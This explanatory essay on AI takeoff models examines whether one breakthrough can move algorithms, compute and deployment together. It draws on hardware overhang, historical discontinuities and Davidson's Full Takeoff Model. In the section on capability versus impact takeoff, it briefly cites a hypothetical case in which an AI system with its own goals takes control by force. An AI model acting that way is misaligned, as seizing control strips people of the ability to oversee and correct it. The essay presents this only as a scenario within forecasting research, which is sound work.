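# Can one breakthrough move algorithms, compute and deployment together? Joint shifts in AI takeoff models

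## What takeoff models contain, and three ways their drivers can move together

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI that does a modest share of human cognitive work to AI that does all of it and more. Writers have considered takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to centuries, and some researchers build takeoff models to narrow that range. These resemble growth models in economics. The modeller picks a few quantities, called drivers, whose growth produces AI progress, writes down how each one grows and affects the others, and runs the equations forward. The usual drivers are better algorithms, more computing power ("compute") and wider use of the systems ("deployment"). A modeller can extrapolate a smooth past trend in each, but an event that shifted two or three drivers at once would make the extrapolation wrong for each of them.

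Suppose that a laboratory finds a training algorithm that produces the same model with a tenth of the compute. At first, compute and deployment don't change, because the laboratory has the same chips and its customers use the same products. The laboratory can then train the model it had planned at a tenth of the cost, or keep its budget and train a better one.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning, expects better algorithms to increase spending on compute. *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives two reasons. Large training runs become more attractive because each unit of compute yields more performance. Cheaper AI services also replace other inputs, especially human labour, so total spending on AI services can rise even as their price falls. In the deep learning era, spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold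 while algorithms kept getting more efficient. This shows that better algorithms don't always reduce spending, but not that they caused the rise.

Epoch AI also notes that spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then fell as a share, even though computation kept getting cheaper, possibly because consumer markets had filled up. If today's chatbots were close to a finished product, the tenfold algorithm would probably cut compute spending. Whether the algorithm raises or cuts compute spending therefore depends on how much more AI people would buy if it were better or cheaper, which the algorithm alone does not determine.

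### Algorithms, compute and deployment

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain plausibly comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

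Compute has at least three uses. Training compute goes into the run that produces the final model, experimental compute into the trial runs that show researchers what works, and inference compute into running finished models, for customers or for the laboratory's own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The proportions can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory can therefore increase its training compute without buying more chips, by taking compute from its experiments, so a report that compute rose should specify which use it means.

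Deployment is the use of AI systems in the economy or inside AI laboratories, as distinct from what the systems could do. It depends partly on inference compute. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives the example of an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks but can't replace the people who do them, because there are only enough chips to run one copy.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, argues that cheap copying does not mean deployment must jump as soon as one very capable system exists. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that nearly all software is cheap to copy, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one on the same machines. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can.) On this view, copying may amplify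 a jump in capability, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

Modellers often fold algorithms and training compute into a single number:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

A tenfold better algorithm then counts for as much as ten times the chips. This assumes that an algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If the saving grows with compute, the size of an algorithmic improvement depends on the scale at which it is measured. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also breaks the formula. It reduces the compute needed to match the larger model but, as Epoch AI notes, does not let a laboratory reach capabilities beyond that model with the same compute.

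### How big is a tenfold jump?

A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend in some measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. It has gained 200 units in five years, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

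Now apply the measure to the tenfold algorithm, with illustrative rates. Let algorithmic efficiency improve 3 times a year and training compute grow 4 times a year, so that effective compute grows 12 times a year. Because the growth is exponential, the number of years in a jump is the logarithm of the jump divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

- against the algorithmic trend, ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years
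- against the combined trend, ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

The event is the same in both lines, but it looks smaller in the second because the combined trend covers a factor of ten sooner. If the discovery also led the laboratory to double its training compute at once, effective compute would rise 20-fold, or 1.2 years of combined progress. The algorithmic measure would still be 2.1, so it would not reflect the joint movement.

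None of these figures comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To reach it, the algorithm would have to be about 59,000 times better than its own trend predicts, and effective compute would have to jump about 62 billion-fold. Because the field moves so fast, an event can matter a great deal without counting as a discontinuity.

The sizes also depend on the rate of yearly progress, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI collects estimates and lists 3 times a year as one central estimate for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. It also lists a best guess of 10 times a year for the whole training process, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table shows the example recalculated at those values, with training compute still growing 4 times a year.

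| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Tenfold jump in years of algorithmic progress | Tenfold jump in years of combined progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 50 times | 0.59 | 0.43 |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates an even higher rate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025. This rate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls, not how far the best models advance.

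Everything so far concerns a one-off jump in level, after which progress resumes at its old pace and the field stays 2.1 years ahead of where it would have been. A lasting increase in the growth rate eventually has a larger effect. If algorithmic efficiency went from tripling each year to growing sixfold each year, without any jump, it would overtake the one-off tenfold gain in about 3.3 years and be about 1,000 times above the old trend after ten years.

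History has cases where the two came together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft beat the airspeed trend by 19 years, which is modest by the standards of the AI Impacts collection, but the record then began to climb by 129 mph a year instead of 16. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes high-temperature superconductors as a case of a new rate of progress more than a jump. AI Impacts chose its trends because they looked likely to contain discontinuities, so these cases say little about how often such things happen. They do suggest that a modeller who sees a jump should ask about the slope afterwards, and the slope takes years to measure. (Whether a higher level can itself raise the growth rate depends on the strength of the feedback among the drivers.)

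The measure depends on which trend someone chooses, and this weakness matters for AI. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace calculates that it came about 400 years early against an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbola, which fits the earlier data better. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of how people use the term, raises the same objection about economic trends, noting that anyone who had extrapolated from the 1700s would have got the 1800s badly wrong.

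### Common shock, propagation, correlated uncertainty

Two drivers can rise together for quite different reasons.

In a common shock, one event changes two drivers directly, so neither change has to wait for the other. For example, if a new algorithm lets a laboratory both train and run its models with a tenth of the compute, the laboratory can run ten times as many AI research assistants on its existing inference chips in the same week that its training becomes more efficient.

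In propagation, the event changes one driver, which later changes the others through feedback. For example, a new algorithm yields a better model, which brings in revenue to buy chips for training the next model. Cunningham and colleagues think it is obvious that such effects already occur inside AI firms, but they expect the larger loops through the economy to be slower than the loop inside research. Modellers can also assume a joint rise, as Davidson does in his Full Takeoff Model, where crossing one threshold raises all AI investment.

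Correlated uncertainty is a forecaster's belief that if one unknown parameter is high, another probably is too. It doesn't involve any event. One such parameter is the return to software research, which measures how much algorithmic efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers estimate it partly from the speed of past progress. Epoch AI explains that a forecaster who decides past progress ran at 10 times a year rather than 3 should therefore raise the estimated return as well. A simulation that includes this correlation will produce many futures in which both numbers are high, but that pattern comes from the forecaster's uncertainty and isn't evidence that a breakthrough would move both.

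Common shocks and propagation both describe events in the world, so we can in principle tell them apart by observation, most obviously by timing. After a common shock, both drivers start to move at once, while propagation takes at least as long as its slowest step, which for compute may be building a data centre. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations finance AI laboratories more than current revenue does, so spending plans may jump within days of a discovery. The number of working chips can't jump that quickly, so the date chips come into use is better evidence than the date of an announcement.

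A cleaner test holds the first driver, training efficiency, fixed. The laboratory would use its discovery to run models but keep training them with the old algorithm. If deployment still rises, the discovery acts on deployment directly. If deployment rises only once training efficiency improves, the discovery acts through training efficiency. Nobody can run this experiment on a whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a smaller, related experiment in which laboratories give research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and experimental compute. That would be expensive, so as a cheaper substitute they propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

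Growth in compute may also cause algorithmic breakthroughs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed the largest past algorithmic advances and found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. If that is right, holding compute fixed would often have prevented the breakthrough, and a modeller who treats the algorithm as the original shock has missed an earlier cause.

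The *Great Eastern* shows how hard it can be, even with hindsight, to tell whether one jump caused another. In 1866 the ship laid the second working transatlantic telegraph cable, which also brought a jump in message speed, equal to more than 1,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace doubts that one discontinuity caused the other. A cable had already worked for about a month in 1858 without the ship's help, which is about as close as history comes to holding one driver fixed. She wonders whether the two shared a cause, perhaps a time and place that favoured lone enthusiasts with ambitious projects, but with a single pair of events this remains a guess.

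### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

A model's answer also depends on how it defines takeoff. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how fast AI capabilities improve as they approach and pass human level, from impact takeoff, which is how fast AI's effect on the world grows. His main measure of capability takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His measures of impact takeoff include the time between world economic growth of 5% a year and 20% a year.

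AI's impact can take off more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Regulation, safety concerns or slow adoption could spread the impact of a fast capability takeoff over decades. Physical bottlenecks would also slow the impact. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold while physical capital and technology stay fixed. Impact takes off faster than capabilities if adoption delays shrink as the systems improve. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost completely until a system with its own goals takes control by force, and the whole impact arrives at once.

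History is a poor guide to the size of the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. It contrasts this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. These figures measure different things, since signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory around it, and productivity gains can be slow even when adoption is fast.

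Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for the two to diverge. AI might become very good at the narrow task of optimising algorithms while its broader, economically valuable skills improve slowly, for example because good training data for them are scarce. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate inside the laboratories without a similar acceleration in economic growth. If the discoverer of the tenfold algorithm used the savings to run more research assistants and released no new product, the result could be a faster capability takeoff and heavy deployment within one company, with no visible change in GDP for some time.

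## A missing algorithm that meets hardware already built

The case for a joint jump is much stronger if the chips come before the algorithm. Suppose companies have filled their data centres with chips for ordinary AI systems, and then somebody finds the one missing idea needed for human-level AI. The new system could run in a great many copies within weeks. AI would become more capable, more numerous and more widely used at about the same time, although only the software had changed. Researchers call such a stock of ready computing power a hardware overhang. If chips were scarce, the same algorithm would spread slowly, because companies would first have to build the machines to run it.

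### The same chips, before and after

In an example with invented round numbers, the world's AI chips can together perform 10²¹ operations per second and one copy of an AI worker needs 10¹⁷, so the chips can run 10,000 copies. A new algorithm then does the same work with a hundredth of the compute.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock, in operations per second | 10²¹ | 10²¹ |
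| Operations per second that one copy needs | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| Copies the stock can run | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Usable compute, in old-algorithm operations per second | 10²¹ | 10²³ |

Nobody has made a new chip, but the existing chips now do work that would have taken a hundred times as many before. The bottom row only restates the algorithmic gain, so a modeller who entered the discovery as both a hundredfold jump in efficiency and a hundredfold jump in compute would count it twice.

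The existing chips could run at most a million copies. If current customers keep 90% of the chips, only 100,000 copies can run, and someone still has to find work for them. The example also assumes that the gain arrives all at once. If efficiency instead tripled every year, the hundredfold gain would take about 4.2 years. The same chips could run 30,000 copies after one year and 90,000 after two, so there would be no joint jump.

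AI Impacts describes one reason to expect an overhang. Searching for a design probably takes much more computation than training a system, and training takes much more than running it. By the time the search succeeds, there should therefore be enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts thinks this argument is weak, because those chips would already be running slightly worse software.

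### The routes to a jump

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) sets out the argument as a graph, in which nodes are disputed claims and arrows link claims that bear on one another. The graph centres on high-level machine intelligence (human-level AI, for short), which means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. One part of the graph covers self-sustaining feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. The part relevant here is separate and covers a jump without such feedback, either on the way to human level or just beyond it.

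For a jump on the way to human level, Martin and Eth first ask whether hardware or software comes last. If hardware does, the outcome depends on whether a system with slightly too little compute is almost as good as one with enough. If so, capability climbs smoothly as chips arrive. They give this a fixed probability for each type of AI and admit that it needs more detail.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. In one admittedly cartoonish example, extra compute raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend. But the larger model can plan over a year instead of a day, so it could run a company, while the smaller one can't do much more than write news articles. Test accuracy doesn't capture this huge jump in economic usefulness, yet nearly all the evidence about how AI responds to compute comes from tests of this kind.

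If the software is finished last, the final piece may be a "missing gear", a part without which the rest of the system does almost nothing. Martin and Eth's example is whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain. Developers who are 99% of the way there presumably have far less than 99% of the abilities. A missing gear is the clearest case of this section's argument, because everything else, including the chips, can accumulate before anyone sees much benefit.

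Without a missing gear, the size of the last step depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth assume that these are roughly equal in size. With four left, each would close a quarter of the remaining gap, and with a hundred, each would close 1%. They count three major paradigms in AI so far (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. "Few" means at most two new paradigms and nine breakthroughs, and "intermediate" means 3 to 9 paradigms and 10 to 100 breakthroughs. The last step makes a large jump likely only if few remain.

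These ranges are provisional, since Martin and Eth haven't settled what counts as a breakthrough. They also depend heavily on the assumption that breakthroughs are equal in size. If one breakthrough is worth more than all the others together, a long list could still contain a large jump, and the last breakthrough on a short list could be small.

A jump just beyond human level could happen because the first system to reach that level overshoots it by a wide margin, or because an overhang lets developers scale that system up immediately. But Martin and Eth don't think an overhang is enough by itself, because systems that approach human level gradually use up the spare chips along the way, as in the tripling example. An overhang does greatly enlarge a jump that has some other cause.

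Martin and Eth say that the arrows in this graph stand for probabilistic influence, so not every arrow is a cause. One runs against the direction of cause, from short timelines for human-level AI to a higher probability that few breakthroughs remain. Building AI sooner wouldn't reduce the number of ideas it requires, but learning that AI is close should change a forecaster's estimate of that number. The arrow from difficulty to breakthroughs similarly reflects correlated uncertainty, because if progress near human level is hard, more separate breakthroughs probably lie ahead. The arrow from overhang to the size of a jump describes a mechanism, since more chips would let a new system run in more copies. Someone using the graph to predict the effects of an event would first have to separate the arrows that describe mechanisms from those that reflect correlated uncertainty.

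Martin and Eth also mention a complication that counts against this scenario. Researchers can often use more compute to get a result that a better idea would have achieved with less. So the more spare chips there are, the earlier somebody can run an inefficient version of the missing algorithm. A large overhang might therefore give the world advance warning of the jump it was supposed to amplify.

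### Yudkowsky and Christiano on what comes just before

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagree about how useful that clumsy version would be. They debated the question in 2021, in a written exchange about Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Both expect AI to eventually improve itself explosively. According to Martin and Eth's summary, Christiano expects the world economy to go through complete doublings before then, each taking about a year, while Yudkowsky expects no significant doublings of that kind.

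Yudkowsky grants that every invention has precursors but thinks they often have almost no effect on the world. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. If AI is like this, a breakthrough system will have a slightly worse precursor that hardly anyone needs to care about.

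Christiano replies that before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the economy. Its owners can make up for its faults by running more copies, running it faster or making it larger. By the time the better system arrives, the slightly worse one will have taken the easy opportunities and much of the hardware.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason to side with Christiano. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then accept costs nearly a hundred times higher to reach that speed. Bullet speed and price would both jump, but value for money would not. The argument works well when investors can see the threshold and know roughly how to reach it. It is harder to apply to a missing algorithm, because nobody knows which research to pay for.

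In the worked example, the old algorithm already ran 10,000 copies. Christiano would expect those copies to earn money, attract investment and show up in the statistics before the hundredfold gain. Yudkowsky's jump requires the number of copies to be close to zero, because the old system can't do the job however many chips it gets. So the dispute depends less on the size of the overhang than on whether a crude version of the algorithm works at all with enough compute.

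### Byrnes and the brain-like paradigm

Large language models succeeded through years of improvement and enormous data centres, which persuaded many researchers that Yudkowsky's picture was wrong. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends a version of it. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, believes that language models will never scale to superintelligence and that a different kind of learning algorithm will reach it abruptly. He doesn't argue for the claim about language models, though much of the rest of the paper depends on it.

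His evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human brain. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and humans used it without modification to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. He concedes that very profitable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long, but offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions.

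Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need about one consumer gaming chip, both to train and to run at human speed. This implies at least a thousand times less training compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations instead of 2 × 10²⁵. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He also expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of such systems, a far larger overhang than in the worked example.

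He thinks the remaining research would be short, too. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow after 0 to 30 person-years of work, and within two years at most. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, has millions of person-years between those points. Byrnes explains the contrast with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

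Optimisation power is the effort put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but the effort supplied by AIs that do research grows even faster. In Byrnes's account, low recalcitrance alone produces a fast takeoff, so AI doesn't need to help improve itself.

Byrnes expects little or no deployment before superintelligence, even inside the laboratory. With such low compute costs, the developers wouldn't need customers' money, and an engineer would do better to improve the system than to release it. A forecaster who tracked revenue or usage would therefore see no warning, and nothing like Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

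Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made Christiano's argument against this in a reply under the post. He expects weak versions of the new approach to come first, probably in combination with language models, and the approach to become viable first at massive scale. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also argues that an approach with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which still took years of work.

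They also disagree about what would slow progress down. Byrnes says a gradual takeoff requires a bottleneck that keeps the new system impressive but below superintelligence for years, and he can't see what it would be. Greenblatt answers that early versions might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much compute as the brain, and that closing this gap would take time. Meanwhile, progress would depend on how fast developers could get more chips, though he grants that data centres left over from language models would help a great deal.

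Greenblatt uses the game of Go to estimate how much improvement an overhang would allow. Based on AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations in the distribution of human players, takes 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects slower returns for AI systems that are matching top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held throughout, the same gain would take about 38,000 times more compute. A hundredfold overhang might be enough at the Go rate but would fall far short at the slower one.

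Byrnes replies that weak versions will exist but will only do things that language models can already do, so almost nobody will pay attention to them. He compares language models to the older Go programs that AlphaGo surpassed, and the new approach to AlphaGo itself. Greenblatt points out that the comparison suggests language models will first automate a good deal of human work and then be overtaken by a new approach using vast computing resources, which is a very different scenario from a small team with a few chips.

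Another commenter argues that evolution improves things step by step, so each innovation in the brain must have been useful when it appeared, and partial copies of the brain should be useful too. Someone else replies that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person copying a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. A machine that was developed gradually can therefore still have a missing gear for someone who copies it. Byrnes expects something like the copying route, where researchers can use 100,000 neuroscience papers to fill in the details once somebody understands the outline.

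Commenters also disagree about whether a much better algorithm exists. One notes that several rival designs have matched the transformer without substantially exceeding it, and takes this as a sign that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another objects that the bottleneck may come from the approach all these designs share, in which case a brain-like system could avoid it. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes similarly argues that language models' long run of efficiency gains, to the extent that it is real, comes from their reliance on data and compute and wouldn't carry over to such a system.

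The brain is good evidence that an efficient general learning algorithm can exist. It is much weaker evidence about how an unfinished or inefficient version would perform, and the scenario depends on those versions being nearly useless.

### How often one invention breaks several trends

AI Impacts examined 38 hand-picked technological trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one equal to more than a hundred. There were 88 jumps in total, 39 of them above a hundred years. Many stand out only against patchy data, so AI Impacts also judged which ones departed clearly from the earlier trend. Fourteen of the jumps above a hundred years did, and they came from ten events.

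Three of the ten events broke more than one trend. By Grace's account, the Pyramid of Djoser broke three records for the height of structures, the *Great Eastern* broke two for the size of ships, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight broke the speed records for carrying passengers and for carrying weapons. In each case the trends measured almost the same thing. None of the ten events produced a clear hundred-year jump in two quite different quantities, such as performance and cost. However, AI Impacts mostly picked a few measures that suited each invention and didn't search for joint movement, so it could have missed a real case.

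Transatlantic flight is the closest historical match to an overhang. Aeroplanes got faster for years after 1903 without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. When their range became sufficient in 1919, the record reflected all those speed improvements at once, and the winning crew averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace sees the same pattern in the first intercontinental missile of 1957, and notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. AI forecasters have a harder task because, although they can easily count chips, they can't plot progress towards an algorithm that nobody has described.

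The record also gives Christiano some support. Jumps were most common in product features that are desirable but not the main point, like the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years.

### Nuclear weapons: explosive power against cost

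Nuclear weapons are a useful test because researchers have looked at both their performance and their cost. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress in one step. Costs, measured in 2014 dollars, show a very different pattern.

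| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, average with development costs | $111,000 |

On these figures, the bomb brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The evidence is weak because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, the nuclear prices cover much more, and AI Impacts found no long series of prices. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds comparable costs per ton during the war, but estimates that by 1950, with more than a hundred weapons in stock, nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much per death as firebombing. The large cost advantage therefore came some years after the jump in power.

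But nuclear weapons had no overhang. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on building factories and producing fissile material, and by late 1946 the United States had made only nine bombs. If the factories and material had already existed for some other purpose, the new design could have spread much faster and at much lower cost. The hardware for human-level AI might already exist when the algorithm is found, so the slow improvement in the cost of nuclear weapons is poor evidence that a new algorithm would be slow to produce benefits.

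The test also misses part of Yudkowsky's analogy. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that he is comparing AI with a single nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material. This comparison is unrelated to the jump in explosive power between 1940 and 1945, which AI Impacts attributes mainly to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction. So a modeller could accept the whole cost table and still think that AI has a critical point.

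Money and explosive power did rise together in the 1940s. From about 1939, physicists mostly came to believe that nuclear weapons were feasible, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on them. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the government may have spent so much because it expected the jump in explosive power. If so, the investment preceded the breakthrough and was partly a response to the prospect of it. An AI hardware overhang could arise in the same way. If investors buy chips because they expect far better algorithms, their anticipation will be the reason the hardware is already in place when the algorithm arrives.

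## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: one threshold that raises all AI investment

If investors buy chips because they expect better algorithms, a forecaster needs to know when they start to expect them. In the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built at the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy, governments and companies "wake up" once AI could take over about 6% of the world's cognitive work. Several kinds of AI investment then start to grow faster at the same time.

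### From spending to automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts from the largest training run in the world at any given time. Its effective compute is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means algorithmic efficiency, and operations per dollar measures the quality of the chips. Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If software and chip quality each grow 30% a year and spending grows 40%, effective compute grows 100% a year. (Davidson uses continuous rates, so 100% means multiplying by about 2.7 each year and 22% means a rise of about 25%.)

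He then splits the spending into global spending on chips and the share of the world's chips that goes to the largest training run. That share can rise before any factory makes a new chip.

Davidson models progress in chips and software with a growth model from economics, in which each doubling of cumulative research doubles the quality of the product a fixed number of times. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he estimates that number at 5.2 for chips, because the performance per dollar of graphics processors grew 28% a year between 2006 and 2022 while cumulative research spending grew 5.4% a year.

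The software estimate is less certain. In image recognition, efficiency grew 52% a year and research spending grew about 20%, which gives 2.5 doublings. Davidson halves this to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would probably progress more slowly towards something nobody has built. Without the halving, human-level AI would arrive about three years earlier.

Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. In Davidson's central scenario, a training run equivalent to 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms is enough for AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. He thinks the gap could be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude.

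Automation then speeds up both research and the wider economy. If AI takes over half the tasks in chip research, the researchers move to the other half, and each remaining task gets twice the labour. Total output doubles if AI keeps pace on its half. AI can also do far more of its tasks than people did, which raises output further, but the tasks left to people limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

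| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The full model adds tasks that neither people nor AI can do without equipment. Davidson makes the "wild guess" that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up chip research about a hundredfold. The compute available for experiments similarly limits the speed-up in software research.

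Faster research produces better chips and software, and a larger economy has more money for training. The next training run therefore uses more effective compute, and the resulting AI automates more tasks. This is propagation, because each change affects the next run only after passing through research or the economy. Gains from AI also multiply gains from human investment. If larger budgets double the resources for chip research and AI doubles what those resources achieve, total research effort quadruples.

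Davidson assumes that organisations use AI for a task as soon as doing so is profitable and there are enough chips to run it. This assumption makes capability and deployment rise together in the model, so the model can't show whether they would in reality. He expects the assumption to hold better in AI laboratories and chip factories than in the rest of the economy, because they don't deal directly with customers and attract less regulation.

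### What changes at wake-up

The 6% threshold weights tasks by how much people earned from doing them in 2020. AI passes it when organisations could profitably hand over that share of the work within a year if they made it a priority, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, equates 6% of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion a year of economic value. AI can pass the threshold before it earns that money. Davidson thinks impressive demonstrations will probably convince governments, armed forces and technology companies well before the revenue arrives.

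Davidson expected a strong reaction because investment was small compared with the possible gains. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he put the AI chip market at about $20 billion a year and all semiconductor research at about $70 billion. He thought AI systems short of human level could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy.

Three of the rates that change at wake-up have a clear value before and after it.

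| Investment | Yearly growth before wake-up | Yearly growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and equipment for chip research | 4% | 17% |
| Labour for AI software research | 20% | 25% |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | 0% from 2030 | about 75%, until it reaches a cap |

World spending on chips grows 22% a year after wake-up. The world economy grows 3% a year without help from AI, so the other 19 points come from chips taking a rising share of world output. For comparison, semiconductor revenue grew 6% a year between 2012 and 2020, and 18% a year between 2018 and 2020. After wake-up, the world also devotes a rapidly growing share of its computing power to AIs that research chips and software.

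Davidson gives inconsistent figures for how fast the share of chips used in the largest run grows. He gives a growth rate of about 75%, roughly a doubling each year, but elsewhere describes a tripling each year, which would be 110%. His estimate that the largest run grows about fivefold a year just after wake-up fits the lower figure.

The investments all change pace on the same day, but the drivers don't all speed up together. Investment in software research was already growing 20% a year, so wake-up only raises the growth of algorithmic efficiency from about 25% to 31% a year. Investment in chip research speeds up much more, but its benefits arrive late because chip quality depends on all the research ever done, and a few years of larger budgets add little to that total. The next table shows this for a budget that had long grown 5% a year and then switches to 17%, leaving out help from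 AI and any slowdown near physical limits.

| Years after wake-up | Growth in cumulative research | Time for chip performance per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% a year | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 8.4% a year | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 10.5% a year | 1.3 years |
| 15 | 14.3% a year | 0.9 years |

Most of the early acceleration comes from moving existing chips into the largest training run. Just after wake-up, the run's rising share of chips supplies about half of the growth in its effective compute. Davidson caps this share at around 10% of the world's annual computing capacity, which a developer could reach by using 30% of the world's capacity for four months. Once the share stops rising, growth in the run's effective compute falls from about fivefold a year to about two and a half times a year, until AI automation speeds it up again.

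This reallocation works much like a hardware overhang. Davidson estimated that the largest training run in 2022 could have been 1,000 to 10,000 times larger before it reached the cap, and he expected this room for growth to shrink to 10 to 100 times by 2030. If human-level AI needed only a hundred times more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of tasks, a single company could buy most of a year's output from a leading chip firm and cross the gap in one training run. He points out that laboratories that train very large models early use up this room, which makes a sudden leap later less likely.

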